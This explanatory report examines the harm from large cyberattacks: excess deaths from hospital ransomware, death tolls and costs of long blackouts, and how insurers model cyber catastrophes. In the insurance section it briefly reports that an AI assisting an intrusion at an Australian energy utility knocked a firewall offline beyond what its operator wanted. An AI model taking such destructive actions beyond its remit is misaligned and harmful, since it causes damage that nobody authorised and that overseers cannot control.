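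The other exception is medical devices that each keep one person alive. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because an attacker with the right equipment could have changed how they worked. Nobody is known to have attacked one. The attacker would have had to get within radio range of each patient, which made it hard to attack many patients at once. Devices that connect to the internet don't have this protection.

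AI's ability to attack thousands of targets at once matters most where the targets share something, as hospitals share patients, staff, suppliers and ambulances. Cyberattacks on hospitals have already caused deaths.

### What happens to patients when hackers hit a hospital?

The most informative study is *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. They built a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 and matched it to Medicare records. They compared attacked hospitals with unattacked ones over the same period, so that a bad flu season, for example, would affect both groups.

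The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 25% in the first week and recovered within about three weeks. To measure deaths, the researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. Ambulances may take the sickest new patients elsewhere during an attack, which could make the hospital appear safer than it is. Among patients already there, deaths in hospital rose by 35 to 41%, from about three in every 100 Medicare patients to about four.

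The estimate of 42 to 67 deaths probably undercounts the people ransomware killed, because it leaves out patients without Medicare, people whom ambulances took to hospitals further away, and people who never went to hospital. It is also uncertain because it is based on a modest number of deaths spread over many hospitals. It is still much stronger evidence than a list of individual cases, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the attacks.

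Attacks can also hurt patients at hospitals that weren't hacked. After ransomware hit a group of hospitals in San Diego in 2021, Dameff and colleagues studied two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different organisation. Patients went there instead of to the hospitals under attack. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35% during the attack compared with the weeks before, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. The study, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, covers only one city.

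### Two deaths, one weak link and one stronger one

In September 2020, ransomware forced the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, to stop accepting emergency patients. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with a life-threatening condition had to go to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. She died, and news reports described her as the first person killed by ransomware. Prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide but dropped that part of the case two months later, concluding that she had been so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

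The evidence linking a cyberattack to a death is stronger in a London case. In June 2024, a ransomware attack disabled Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several large hospitals. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one of several factors that contributed to the death. This doesn't establish that the patient would have lived with a prompt result.

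The Düsseldorf case is weak evidence that ransomware is harmless. The prosecutors had to prove what caused one woman's death, whereas McGlave and her colleagues only had to show that more patients died than expected. If an attack raises 100 patients' risk of death from 3% to 4%, four die on average instead of three, but it may be impossible to tell which of the four would otherwise have survived. A list of people killed by hackers would therefore probably omit most deaths from hospital attacks.

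### What if a thousand hospitals failed at once?

The rough estimate below applies the study to a simultaneous attack on many American hospitals. Several of the inputs are guesses.

1. The country has 5,000 hospitals with an average of 100 inpatients each. This is close to the real total of about half a million inpatients.
2. Half of the inpatients have Medicare. An attack kills one extra person in every 100 of them, as in the study, and half as many among the younger patients, which is a guess.
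3. Each hospital admits 20 people a day. If attacked, it turns away four of them for a week, in line with the fall in the study.
4. Hospitals are in groups of ten, close enough to take each other's patients. Each working hospital can take two extra patients a day. Both figures are invented.
5. People who find a place elsewhere do as well as usual. Of those who don't, 5% die who would otherwise have lived. This is the weakest assumption, because nobody has measured it.

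Deaths among patients already in the hospital when an attack begins are proportional to the number of hospitals attacked. An attack on 1,000 hospitals would kill 500 of the 50,000 Medicare patients affected and 250 of the 50,000 other patients, for a total of 750 deaths.

The patients turned away don't follow this rule. If *k* hospitals in a group of ten are under attack, they turn away 4*k* people a day, and the others can take 2 × (10 − *k*). The number left without a hospital is the difference, or zero if there is enough room:

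| Hospitals attacked in a group of ten | Turned away each day | Places at the others | Left without a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Each new attack adds patients who need a place and also removes a hospital that could have taken some. Going from five hospitals to ten doubles the number of attacks but quadruples the number of people with nowhere to go. The national total therefore depends on where the hospitals are:

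| Attack | Deaths among people already inside | Deaths among people left without a hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hospitals, two in each group | 750 | 0 | 750 |
| 1,000 hospitals, all those in 100 groups | 750 | 1,400 | 2,150 |
| All 5,000 hospitals | 3,750 | 7,000 | 10,750 |

Attacking all 5,000 hospitals would cause about 14 times as many deaths as attacking 1,000 scattered ones, although it involves only five times as many hospitals. The largest total would count as mass deaths by most definitions, but it is far below the MIT survey's threshold of a million deaths. For comparison, about 8,400 people die in the United States on an ordinary day.

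The 5% figure may be too high, since some of the missing patients in the study were probably people whose planned operations could wait. Hospitals would also turn away fewer emergencies if they knew the patients had nowhere else to go, and would treat them using paper records. But the calculation stops after a week. Hospitals in the study could call on outside experts and neighbouring hospitals, and there would not be enough of either to help a thousand hospitals on the same day. Response teams began to run short in October with far fewer victims.

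The hardest part for an attacker would be reaching so many hospitals at once. Criminals have usually attacked one hospital or one chain at a time, and different hospitals run different systems. An attacker would most likely get around this by going through a supplier that many hospitals share. After the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, Tully and colleagues found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could examine (about a third). Most of the affected services came back within six hours, because the update had crashed computers without destroying their data. Malware that spread as widely and wiped the data would leave hospitals working on paper for weeks.

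## How deadly and costly would a long, wide-area blackout be?

A blackout that left 90 million Americans without power for a few days to a few weeks would probably kill thousands of people and cost between $60 billion and $1 trillion. The death toll is extrapolated from shorter or smaller blackouts, and the costs come from a model that nobody has been able to test. The much grimmer claim that 90% of Americans would die within a year of losing the grid comes from a novel, and the expert who endorsed it in Congress cited no model.

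### Would 90% of Americans die?

The claim came up at a July 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulse (EMP). An EMP is a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground, and it can damage electronics and power lines over a huge area. In the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), Representative Roscoe Bartlett describes *One Second After*, a novel he had read before publication. In the book, a weapon explodes about 300 miles above Nebraska and shuts down the country's infrastructure. A year later, 90% of Americans are dead, and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City.

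Bartlett asked William Graham, who chaired a commission on the EMP threat, whether it was realistic that only 10% of the population would survive. "We think that is in the correct range," Graham replied. He acknowledged that no country of 300 million people had ever lost its infrastructure, so he reasoned from the time when most people produced their own food. The surviving 10% would be 30 million people, which he thought was probably about as many as a rural economy could support.

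Thirty million is roughly the American population of 1860, but the land could have fed more people than that, especially with modern seeds and diesel tractors. The estimate also assumes that the power stays off all year and that little food arrives from abroad. Graham had some reason for pessimism about an EMP, because he agreed with Bartlett that it would destroy control computers, large transformers and most cars. A cyberattack on the grid, by contrast, would leave tractors, lorries and ships working. Graham noted that the 2003 Northeast blackout damaged nothing in the power system, which is why operators could restore supply within two days.

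Later versions of the claim dropped his caveats. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, told the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) in written testimony that a nuclear EMP or a severe solar storm could kill 90% of Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. Starvation is a real danger, since Graham estimated that an average city has about three days' food. A blackout that stopped deliveries nationwide for months could be far deadlier than any on record, but nobody has shown that it would kill 90% of the population or that a cyberattack could cause such a blackout.

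### The "Business Blackout" scenario

The best-known model of a long blackout caused by hackers is much less extreme. In *Business Blackout* (2015), Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the University of Cambridge imagined a group that hires hackers to plant malware in the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States. The hackers wait for months, then in July disable safety systems and force 50 large generators out of step with the grid, as engineers did in the Aurora test.

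Those 50 are only about 7% of the region's large generators, but losing them suddenly destabilises the grid. The blackout covers fifteen states and Washington, DC, and leaves 93 million people without power. The scenario realistically limits the attackers' success. Their software reaches more than 100 sites, but protective relays, which disconnect equipment when conditions become dangerous, defeat the attack at 57% of the control rooms.

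The scenario has three versions:

| | Standard | Longer | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time until 90% of the region has power | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Average time without power | 3.8 days | 8.1 days | 13.8 days |
| Direct losses | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| Lost economic output over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |

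In the standard version, half the region has electricity again within three days, so the average time without power is much shorter than the headline two weeks. If all 93 million people lost power for the full two weeks, their total time without it would be almost four times as long.

The bottom row depends heavily on guesses about what happens after the power returns. During the blackout, the model stops exports from the region and halves consumption and labour productivity there. In the standard version, these changes reduce national consumption by 0.61% for one quarter. In 2015, 0.61% of a quarter's economic output was less than $30 billion, so most of the $243 billion must come from elsewhere in the model, such as an assumed fall in confidence of 5% in the standard version and 20% in the extreme version.

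The scenario describes deaths but doesn't include a death toll. People die in road and industrial accidents, hospital generators fail, and heat kills nursing home residents. A chemical leak into the water supply makes 10,000 people ill.

Lloyd's called the scenario "improbable" but judged it to be within the 1-in-200-year range that insurers must be able to withstand. That implies an annual probability of at least 0.5%, or about 5% over a decade. Lloyd's also stressed that the scenario is not a prediction, and the evidence for the probability looks weak. The technical supplement, *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015), uses data on 1,102 American outages between 2002 and 2014 to calculate how often large ones happen. Storms and equipment faults caused many of the largest, so their frequency can't show how often someone will attack the grid.

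The data also contain impossible figures. According to one entry, thunderstorms in July 2012 cut off 330,000 megawatts in a single region, but peak demand in that region and its neighbour combined was 194,000 megawatts. Someone probably confused the units. If the 1-in-200 judgement relied on these calculations, it deserves very little weight.

### What happened in real blackouts?

Researchers have measured deaths in several large blackouts, though none of these combined the size and duration of the scenario.

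| Blackout | Duration | People without power | Deaths | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, August 2003 | About a day | 8 million | About 90 | Excess deaths |
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | 84 days on average by the end of the year | 3.3 million | 64 | Official attribution |
| | | | 2,975 | Excess deaths |
| | | | 4,645 | Household survey |
| Texas, February 2021 | Up to about four days | Over 4.5 million homes and businesses | 246 | Official attribution |
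| | | | About 700 | Excess deaths |
| Spain, April 2025 | About 10 hours | About 45 million | 7 | Official attribution |
| | | | 167 | Excess deaths |
| Portugal, April 2025 | About 10 hours | About 10 million | 1 | Official attribution |
| | | | No clear excess | Excess deaths |

Anderson and Bell (2012) used daily deaths in New York from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many people would have died there without the blackout, allowing for weather and season. Accidental deaths were 122% higher than expected, and deaths from disease were 25% higher. The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists some likely reasons: frail people had to climb stairs when lifts stopped, ambulances took longer to answer calls, and pharmacies closed.

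The Spanish figure is uncertain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used a statistical model trained on deaths from 2010 to 2024 to estimate 167 excess deaths over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Nearly all came on the two days after the blackout, which could reflect delayed effects or late registration. The study found no clear excess over the full week, perhaps because the blackout hastened some very frail people's deaths by only a few days.

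An earlier study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 excess deaths, but its range included zero. It examined 162 days from six years and found an equal or larger three-day excess on 11 other days, most of them in years without a blackout. The Spanish deaths may therefore be partly due to chance. The weather was also mild, so this case is a poor guide to a blackout in a heatwave.

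### Why Puerto Rico has three death tolls

Hurricane Maria cut off power to all of Puerto Rico in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months to get it back. The government's original death toll of 64 included only deaths that officials had attributed to the storm. If someone with diabetes died because they couldn't refrigerate their insulin, the death certificate would probably mention only diabetes.

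Researchers at George Washington University instead compared all deaths from September 2017 to February 2018 with the number expected. They adjusted for the many people who had left the island, since a smaller population should have fewer deaths. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths, with a range from 2,658 to 3,290, and the government adopted 2,975 as the official toll.

The highest figure comes from a survey that Kishore and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018. They asked 3,299 randomly chosen households about deaths between the hurricane and the end of the year. The households reported 38, a much higher death rate than the official one for 2016, and applying the difference to the whole island gave an estimate of 4,645 extra deaths. Because 38 deaths is a small sample, the true number could have been anywhere from 793 to 8,498. The other study's estimate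 is well within that range, so the two are consistent.

Neither study can separate the effects of the blackout from those of the rest of the disaster, which also destroyed homes and blocked roads. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home Residents After Hurricane Irma* came closer, because it compared nursing homes that lost power with those that kept it. It found that deaths were roughly 25% higher within seven days in the nursing homes that lost power, and about 10% higher within 30 days.

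How deadly a blackout is depends heavily on the weather. In February 2021, power stations and gas supplies in Texas froze, and the grid operator had to cut off power to millions of customers. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from hypothermia. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 by comparing total deaths with the expected number.

### From past blackouts to a large one

These cases can be compared by excess deaths per million person-days without power, a measure that counts a million people without power for one day the same as 100,000 people for ten days. New York had about 11 deaths by this measure, and Spain had about 9, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 16. Puerto Rico had about 11, using the estimate of 2,975 deaths, but the true rate was probably lower because the average outage of 84 days leaves out outages that continued into 2018. In a University of Houston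 survey, 69% of Texans in the affected area said they had lost power, for an average of 42 hours. That implies a rate between 8 and 22, depending on which death toll is right.

The rates are surprisingly similar. Some of that must be luck, since cold caused many of the Texas deaths and a hurricane had just hit Puerto Rico, but ten deaths per million person-days without power is a reasonable starting point. At that rate, the standard version of the Lloyd's scenario would kill about 3,500 people and the extreme version about 13,000. A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would kill about 7,000.

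These figures are more likely to be too low than too high for a blackout of several weeks. Puerto Rico received food, fuel and engineers from outside, and many residents left. Neighbouring states could not do as much for 93 million people. Hospitals would also compete with water utilities and phone companies for diesel to run backup generators. If the death rate tripled as supplies ran out, the extreme version would kill about 40,000 people.

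The 90% claim goes far beyond the evidence. At the rate seen so far, a year without power for all 340 million Americans would kill about 1.2 million people, or 0.4% of the population. The real toll would surely be higher, because deliveries of food and clean water would fail. But for 90% to die, the average death rate would have to be about 250 times as high as in any of these blackouts except Texas, and more than 100 times as high as the upper estimate there.

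### How economists price a blackout

The direct losses in the Lloyd's scenario come from the "value of lost load", which is the cost to customers of each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity they need but don't get. The calculation for the standard version is simple:

- 93 million people lose power for an average of 3.78 days, which comes to about 350 million person-days.
- The region normally uses about 28 kWh per person per day, including electricity for businesses, so customers miss out on about 9.85 billion kWh.
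- The average value of a lost kWh is about $6.18, so the total is about $61 billion.

This is about $173 per person per day, close to the roughly $143 implied by Van der Merwe's benchmark of $100 billion for a week without power for 100 million people.

The estimated cost is proportional to the value assigned to each lost kWh, which is the least certain number in the calculation. Lloyd's took the values from a survey of 267 business sites in Austria that covered outages of up to 48 hours, and the modellers applied the 48-hour values to a blackout lasting weeks. If they had used the survey's four-hour values, the average would have been about $13 per kWh and the total about $129 billion. At $3 per kWh, the total would have been $30 billion.

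It is unclear even whether the value should rise or fall over several weeks. The modellers expected it to keep falling, because the first hour does the most harm to a typical business and people adapt. But in the data they used, the value for households rises from $1.70 per kWh in a four-hour outage to $2.21 in a 48-hour one. After a week, some firms would have adapted, while others would have run out of stock or money.

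A blackout's duration alone can be a poor guide to its cost. According to Lloyd's, a two-month blackout in central Auckland, New Zealand, in 1998 cost $56 million, while a two-minute outage in Taiwan in 1997 cost $11 million, mostly at one plastics factory. Businesses in Auckland could move staff to parts of the city that still had power, but a blackout covering 15 states would leave businesses with nowhere nearby to move them.

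The 2021 Texas outages are a more relevant test. At $173 per person per day, they would have cost about $5 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas cited early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion for the freeze and outages together. Much of that was damage from the cold, such as burst pipes, which the method doesn't cover. A cyberattack in mild weather wouldn't cause most of that damage, but one during a severe freeze might cause $100 billion in damage while affecting far fewer people than van der Merwe's benchmark suggests.

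Other methods also have trouble with long outages. Economists can ask customers how much they would pay to avoid a blackout, but few people know what three weeks without power would cost them. Input-output models trace the damage through supply chains, using tables of what each industry buys from the others. They usually assume that factories need inputs in fixed proportions, so a car factory that gets half its usual steel makes half as many cars. This assumption exaggerates the loss when firms can find other suppliers or catch up later, and it can understate the loss when a plant can't operate without a cheap input, such as water treatment chemicals.

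These methods normally exclude deaths. American regulators value preventing one death at around $13 million, so 3,500 deaths would add about $45 billion to the standard version's $61 billion in direct losses.

### What determines how long the power stays off?

Most power stations need electricity to start, so when the whole grid is down, operators begin with a few stations that can start alone, such as hydroelectric dams or plants with diesel generators. They use these to power nearby lines and larger stations, then reconnect customers in small groups to keep supply and demand balanced. Finally, they join the restored areas together. If they reconnect too many customers at once, the area can black out again and they have to start over.

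Restarting a grid can be quick if the equipment is intact and neighbouring grids still have power. Spain received electricity from France and Morocco during its restart in April 2025. The blackout began at 12:33, and Konstantinoudis and Riou report that operators had reconnected parts of the north and Andalusia by about 17:00. Operators had restored about 99% of demand by 07:00 the next morning. Texas, which has few connections to other grids, came within four minutes and 37 seconds of a total collapse in 2021. Its grid operator warned that restarting after a total collapse could have taken weeks or longer.

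Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines, can take years to replace if they are damaged. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build many of them to order. In 2008, Bartlett said it would take about a year and a half to buy one from abroad, and in recent years utilities have often had to wait two to four years. Utilities keep some spares and can often route power around a missing transformer, so losing one or two rarely causes a long blackout, but losing dozens in the same region could.

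Power can return before repairs are complete, however. In the standard version of the Lloyd's scenario, the damaged generators are out of service for an average of three and a half months, but 90% of the region has power again after two weeks. The delay comes mainly from utilities not knowing why the generators failed. They would rather lose two weeks' revenue than reconnect undamaged generators and see them destroyed too. Faster analysis of the malicious software, which AI might help with, could shorten this kind of blackout considerably.

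The blackout also makes repairs harder. Phone masts run out of battery power within hours, petrol stations can't pump fuel, and crews struggle to locate faults. Some gas pipelines use electric compressors, so a power cut can reduce the gas supply to power stations needed to restore electricity. These problems get worse with time, so utilities have a strong reason to restore as much power as they can in the first few days.

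### Could hackers keep a grid down for weeks?

Hackers could probably black out a large region for hours or days, but keeping it dark for weeks would be much harder. When a utility loses its control computers, it can send crews to substations to operate the breakers by hand. Ukrainian utilities ended the 2015 blackout this way, although their control systems took months to recover.

Manual operation might work less well in a larger and more automated grid. A utility with hundreds of substations may not have enough trained staff to send to all of them, and the staff need working phones or radios to coordinate. Power stations also rely on automatic controls that people can't easily replace. Closing breakers by hand could damage equipment if the attackers had disabled protective relays, as the hackers in Kyiv may have tried to do in 2016. At the House Armed Services Committee hearing, Graham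 warned that operators who tried to restart the system without understanding what had happened might do more harm than the original attack. He was talking about an EMP, but the danger would be similar after a sophisticated cyberattack.

Attackers could also try to strike again during the restart. Utilities could make this difficult by disconnecting their control systems from outside networks once they knew they were under attack. Malicious code already on the equipment would still be a threat, so utilities would have to check or replace each device before trusting it.

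A blackout lasting several weeks therefore seems to require either physical damage at many sites or enough uncertainty to stop utilities from reconnecting undamaged equipment. Hacking has never caused physical damage on anything like that scale. Creating uncertainty would require less of the attacker, but utilities would become less likely to keep equipment disconnected as engineers learned more about the attack and political pressure to restore power grew each day.

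### The Pentagon's 90-day plan

The American military is preparing for a much longer loss of power. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced FORTRESS, a programme to make major bases independent of the civilian grid. A standard for bases to sustain essential operations for at least 90 days without outside help became public in October, but accounts differ on whether it was already an order. *Pentagon orders bases to plan for 90 days without the grid* (Lin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still developing the requirement, which would cover major bases in the continental United States. *What is FORTRESS?* (Cook, 2026) describes a memo in which Hegseth wrote that most bases would need to meet the standard.

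The standard covers water, fuel and communications as well as electricity. *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* describes a far less demanding requirement: the U.S. Army is seeking power plants that could keep critical missions at seven sites running for at least 14 days. Britain's Be Ready campaign, which began on 22 October, asks households to prepare for only three days of disruption.

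The Pentagon is planning for a war in which an unspecified enemy might bomb or sabotage power stations and cut supply lines as well as launching cyberattacks, so ninety days is not a forecast of how long a cyberattack alone would keep the power off. Military planners also have good reason to prepare for unlikely events, because a base that loses power during a war may be unable to fight.

The plan does show that the Pentagon considers dependence on the civilian grid a serious weakness. Ending that dependence will be slow and expensive. Lin cites a senior official who said that officials were still assessing about 500 bases and that fully meeting the goal could take decades. Lin also cites an estimate by *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that the cost could reach tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

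## How is the cost of a future cyber catastrophe modelled?

Insurers estimate the cost of a future cyber catastrophe by simulating thousands of years of attacks and failures and adding up the claims. In 2023, three commercial models produced estimates of between $15.6 billion and $33.4 billion for the worldwide insured loss that has a 1-in-200 chance of being exceeded each year. Lloyd's published a much larger figure that year, $3.5 trillion for an attack on payments, but that figure measures lost economic output over five years. All these figures depend on assumed frequencies that nobody has been able to check against a real catastrophe.

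### How an insurer's model works

Insurers worry most about accumulation, when one shared cause, such as a failed cloud provider, leads many clients to claim at once. According to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, three firms controlled 70% of global cloud infrastructure in 2024, and three companies process 97% of credit card transactions. A typical model turns such dependencies into a range of losses in four steps, shown here with invented numbers:

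1. The modellers list the shared points of failure, such as cloud providers, operating systems and payment processors.
2. They describe events that could happen at each one and give every event a frequency and a severity. For example, a cloud provider might have a 0.6% chance each year of failing for three days.
3. They work out which policyholders each event would hit and what the policies would pay. Suppose 3,000 clients depend on that provider, each loses $100,000 a day, and the policies pay nothing for the first 12 hours. The insurer owes each client $250,000, or $750 million in total.
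4. A computer simulates 10,000 years, drawing events at random according to their frequencies, and the modellers rank the years by total loss. The 100th-worst year gives the 1-in-100-year loss, and the 50th-worst gives the 1-in-200-year loss. Plotting every year gives a curve of loss against annual probability.

In 2019, the analytics company CyberCube and the broker Guy Carpenter, which arranges reinsurance (insurance for insurers), published a model of this kind. They applied 23 catastrophe scenarios to a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio of standard policies, according to Carrier Management (2019). CyberCube and Guy Carpenter (2019) estimated a 1-in-100-year insured loss of $14.6 billion for the United States, an annual total that can include more than one event.

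### Why the models disagree

Cyber modellers have less to work with than hurricane modellers, who have records of Atlantic storms going back to 1851, can use physics to simulate storms that haven't happened, and know where the insured buildings are. Cyber records cover about thirty years, and much of that history concerns software that hardly anyone still uses. Attackers also change their methods when defences improve. Insurers often don't know which suppliers their clients depend on, let alone which suppliers those suppliers use.

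With so little data, a small change in a guessed frequency can greatly change the result. In the example above, the cloud failure happens in about 60 of the 10,000 simulated years. If every other event costs less, the 1-in-200-year loss, which is the loss in the 50th-worst year, is about $750 million. If the modellers had guessed 0.4% instead of 0.6%, the failure would happen in only about 40 years, and the 50th-worst year would contain a smaller event costing perhaps $300 million. Thirty years without such a failure can't show which guess is right, because the chance of that is 83% at the higher frequency and 89% at the lower one.

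Real models differ about as much. Advisen's *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B* (2023) describes how Guy Carpenter compared models from CyberCube, Guidewire-Cyence and Moody's RMS by running data from 1.8 million policies through them. Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn* reports that the estimates rose at every return period in a later update, apparently from 2024.

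| Published | Where | Return period | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | United States | 100 years | $14.6 billion |
| June 2023 | Worldwide | 50 years | $5.5–24.4 billion |
| June 2023 | Worldwide | 200 years | $15.6–33.4 billion |
| Apparently 2024 | Worldwide | 200 years | Up to $46 billion |

The two ranges from 2023 overlap, so the models' estimates differ even for fairly moderate catastrophes. The chance that insurers lose at least $20 billion in a given year is more than 2% in the highest model and less than 0.5% in the lowest. In all the models, ransomware or other malware causes the largest 1-in-200-year loss. CyberCube estimated that loss at more than $30 billion, with lower losses from cloud failures, according to Digital Watch's *Insurers brace for catastrophic cyber event*.

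AI makes the third step of the modelling harder. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes CyberCube's framework for AI losses, a grid of six families of events against 11 types of insurance policy. CyberCube left the grid blank for insurers to fill in, because the entries depend on the wording of each insurer's policies. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, for example, but not what the company uses it for. Cyber policies also tend to distinguish malicious acts from accidents, and AI agents make that distinction harder to draw. In June 2026, an AI assisting an intrusion at an Australian energy utility knocked a firewall offline, although the human operating it wanted only access.

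The companies behind these estimates benefit financially if insurers worry about accumulation, because CyberCube sells models and Guy Carpenter earns money when insurers buy reinsurance. The circle of experts is also small. A report on accumulation by the Geneva Association (2023), an insurers' research body, names people from Guy Carpenter, Guidewire and RMS alongside university researchers. But insurers that use a model to set prices lose money if it is badly wrong, so unlike people quoted in a news story, they have a financial reason to want accurate numbers.

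### The $3.5 trillion attack on payments

In October 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. They estimated that it would reduce global output by $3.5 trillion over five years. This figure is the average of three versions of the attack, weighted by probability. Lloyd's (2023) gave losses for the mildest and worst versions, and its other figures imply a loss of about $9 trillion for the middle one.

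| Version | Lost output over five years | Probability given by Lloyd's |
|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% (1 in 30 years) |
| Severe | About $9 trillion (implied) | 0.50% (1 in 200 years) |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% (1 in 1,000 years) |

The $3.5 trillion figure is the average cost of the three versions, weighted by probability. It is closest to the cost of the mildest version because that version has 84% of the total probability. The expected loss is $140 billion.

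It is unclear whether the probabilities are annual or cover five years. Lloyd's described them as the chances of an attack within five years, but they look annual, because a 1-in-30-year event has a 3.3% chance of happening each year and about a 16% chance over five years. The chance that one of the three attacks happens is about 4% a year if the probabilities are annual, or about 0.8% a year if they cover five years.

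Even 0.8% is a high probability for an attack that would cost at least 220 times as much as NotPetya. Lloyd's said only that it based the probabilities on "several risk factors". The scenario is better evidence of how much the world economy depends on payments than of how likely such an attack is. As in "Business Blackout", the estimated loss depends heavily on how quickly the modellers assume the economy recovers.

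Financial authorities have also estimated what attacks on finance could cost, though the best-known estimates predate the AI agents of 2026. In a 2020 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee simulated an attack that stops one of the five most active US banks from sending payments for a day. On average, it affected 38% of the payments network. If other banks had responded by hoarding cash, the missed payments could have exceeded two and a half times daily US GDP. Most of those payments would presumably have gone through later, so this figure measures disruption rather than financial loss. The study doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is.

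In April 2024, the International Monetary Fund estimated that extreme losses at individual companies had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. That is a fortieth of the loss in a $100 billion catastrophe. The Financial Stability Board's call to prepare for severe scenarios and the G7's planned drills deal with AI more directly, but neither is an estimate of losses. Hinton describes a report by Swiss Re and the London School of Economics, which warns that attacks could amplify a crisis if they came when markets were already under stress. If so, the cost of an attack on banks would depend heavily on its timing.

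### How much of the damage would insurers pay?

Insurers would pay for only a small part of a catastrophe's cost. The highest of the three insurance models gives an insured loss of $33.4 billion, less than 0.4% of the $9 trillion in lost output in the middle version of the payments attack. Both figures are for a 1-in-200-year loss in 2023, but they describe different events, so the percentage isn't a true insured share. The gap still shows that comparing insured losses directly with lost output would be misleading.

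Swiss Re estimates that 10 to 20% of small and medium-sized companies and 60 to 70% of large ones have cyber insurance (Mixides, 2026, *Swiss Re sees cyber insurance growth opportunity*). Large American companies buy an average of about $120 million in cover. A policy of that size would have paid 4% of the $3.1 billion that the Change Healthcare attack cost UnitedHealth. Over the past five years, an average of ten losses a year would have exceeded $120 million.

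Policies also exclude some of the worst events. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that severely impair a country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude failures of power grids, telecoms networks and other infrastructure outside the policyholder's control. A Chinese attack that blacked out the United States during a war over Taiwan might therefore cost cyber insurers relatively little.

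The probability that the models imply for a $100 billion attack depends on how much of the damage is insured. If insurers covered a sixth of it, they would lose about $17 billion. The annual probability of an insured loss that large, and so of a $100 billion event, is just under 0.5% in the lowest of the 2023 models and more than 2% in the highest. These estimates include accidents as well as attacks, and they predate the AI models of 2026.

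### Why has cyber insurance become cheaper?

Cyber insurance became cheaper in 2026 even as attacks increased. Swiss Re found that rates had fallen worldwide for a fourth consecutive year, by about 5% after falling about 13% in 2025. It expected premiums to total $16.4 billion for the year. The price of reinsurance against major cyber events fell much further, by an average of 32% at the 1 January 2026 renewals, when insurers and reinsurers agree many of their contracts for the year. The Royal Gazette's *Cyber cat price plunges after capacity oversupply* attributes the fall mainly to an excess of capital available for this reinsurance.

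These prices contain little information about the risk of catastrophe, because ordinary claims and competition affect them far more. A $46 billion loss with a 0.5% annual probability adds $230 million a year to expected claims, or 1.4% of premiums. If AI doubled that probability, the extra 1.4% would be hard to detect among price changes of 5% or 13%, though insurers would also need to hold more capital. In July, Dyson (2026) reported that insurers still considered prices adequate, and that one had not yet seen much sign of the mass claims people feared from AI.

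Competition may also be making a catastrophe more expensive for insurers. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* notes that some insurers now offer broader cover for business that clients lose when a supplier is attacked. If many clients share that supplier, one attack leads to many more claims. Much of this risk ends up with reinsurers. In September 2026, Swiss Re and the London School of Economics concluded that extreme accumulation exceeds what private insurers can bear "by definition". They called for combining public money, insurance and capital markets. Swiss Re would benefit if governments took on the worst losses, but the figures above support its conclusion, since even the mildest payments attack scenario would cost about 134 times the world's annual cyber premiums.

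Black October doesn't seem to have caused a sudden rise in cyber insurance prices. On 8 December, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that S&P expected American rates to start rising only in the second half of 2027, if at all, while European rates remained under pressure. In November, *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1* (Green, 2026) reported that reinsurers faced price cuts of 10% or more at the January 2027 renewals. That figure covers reinsurance in general, and cyber prices could move differently.

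### What a catastrophe bond implies

Catastrophe bonds offer more direct evidence because their investors are betting specifically on whether a very large loss will happen. The investors put up money that an insurer can keep if its losses pass a set level. In return, they receive a "spread", which is interest on top of what the money earns as collateral.

Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* reports that the insurer Beazley raised $300 million this way in December 2025, with cover until the end of 2028. The bond's three classes each pay out on Beazley's own losses from a single event.

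| Class | Beazley's loss at which investors start to pay | Modelled annual chance of that | Modelled expected loss per year | Spread per year | Spread divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
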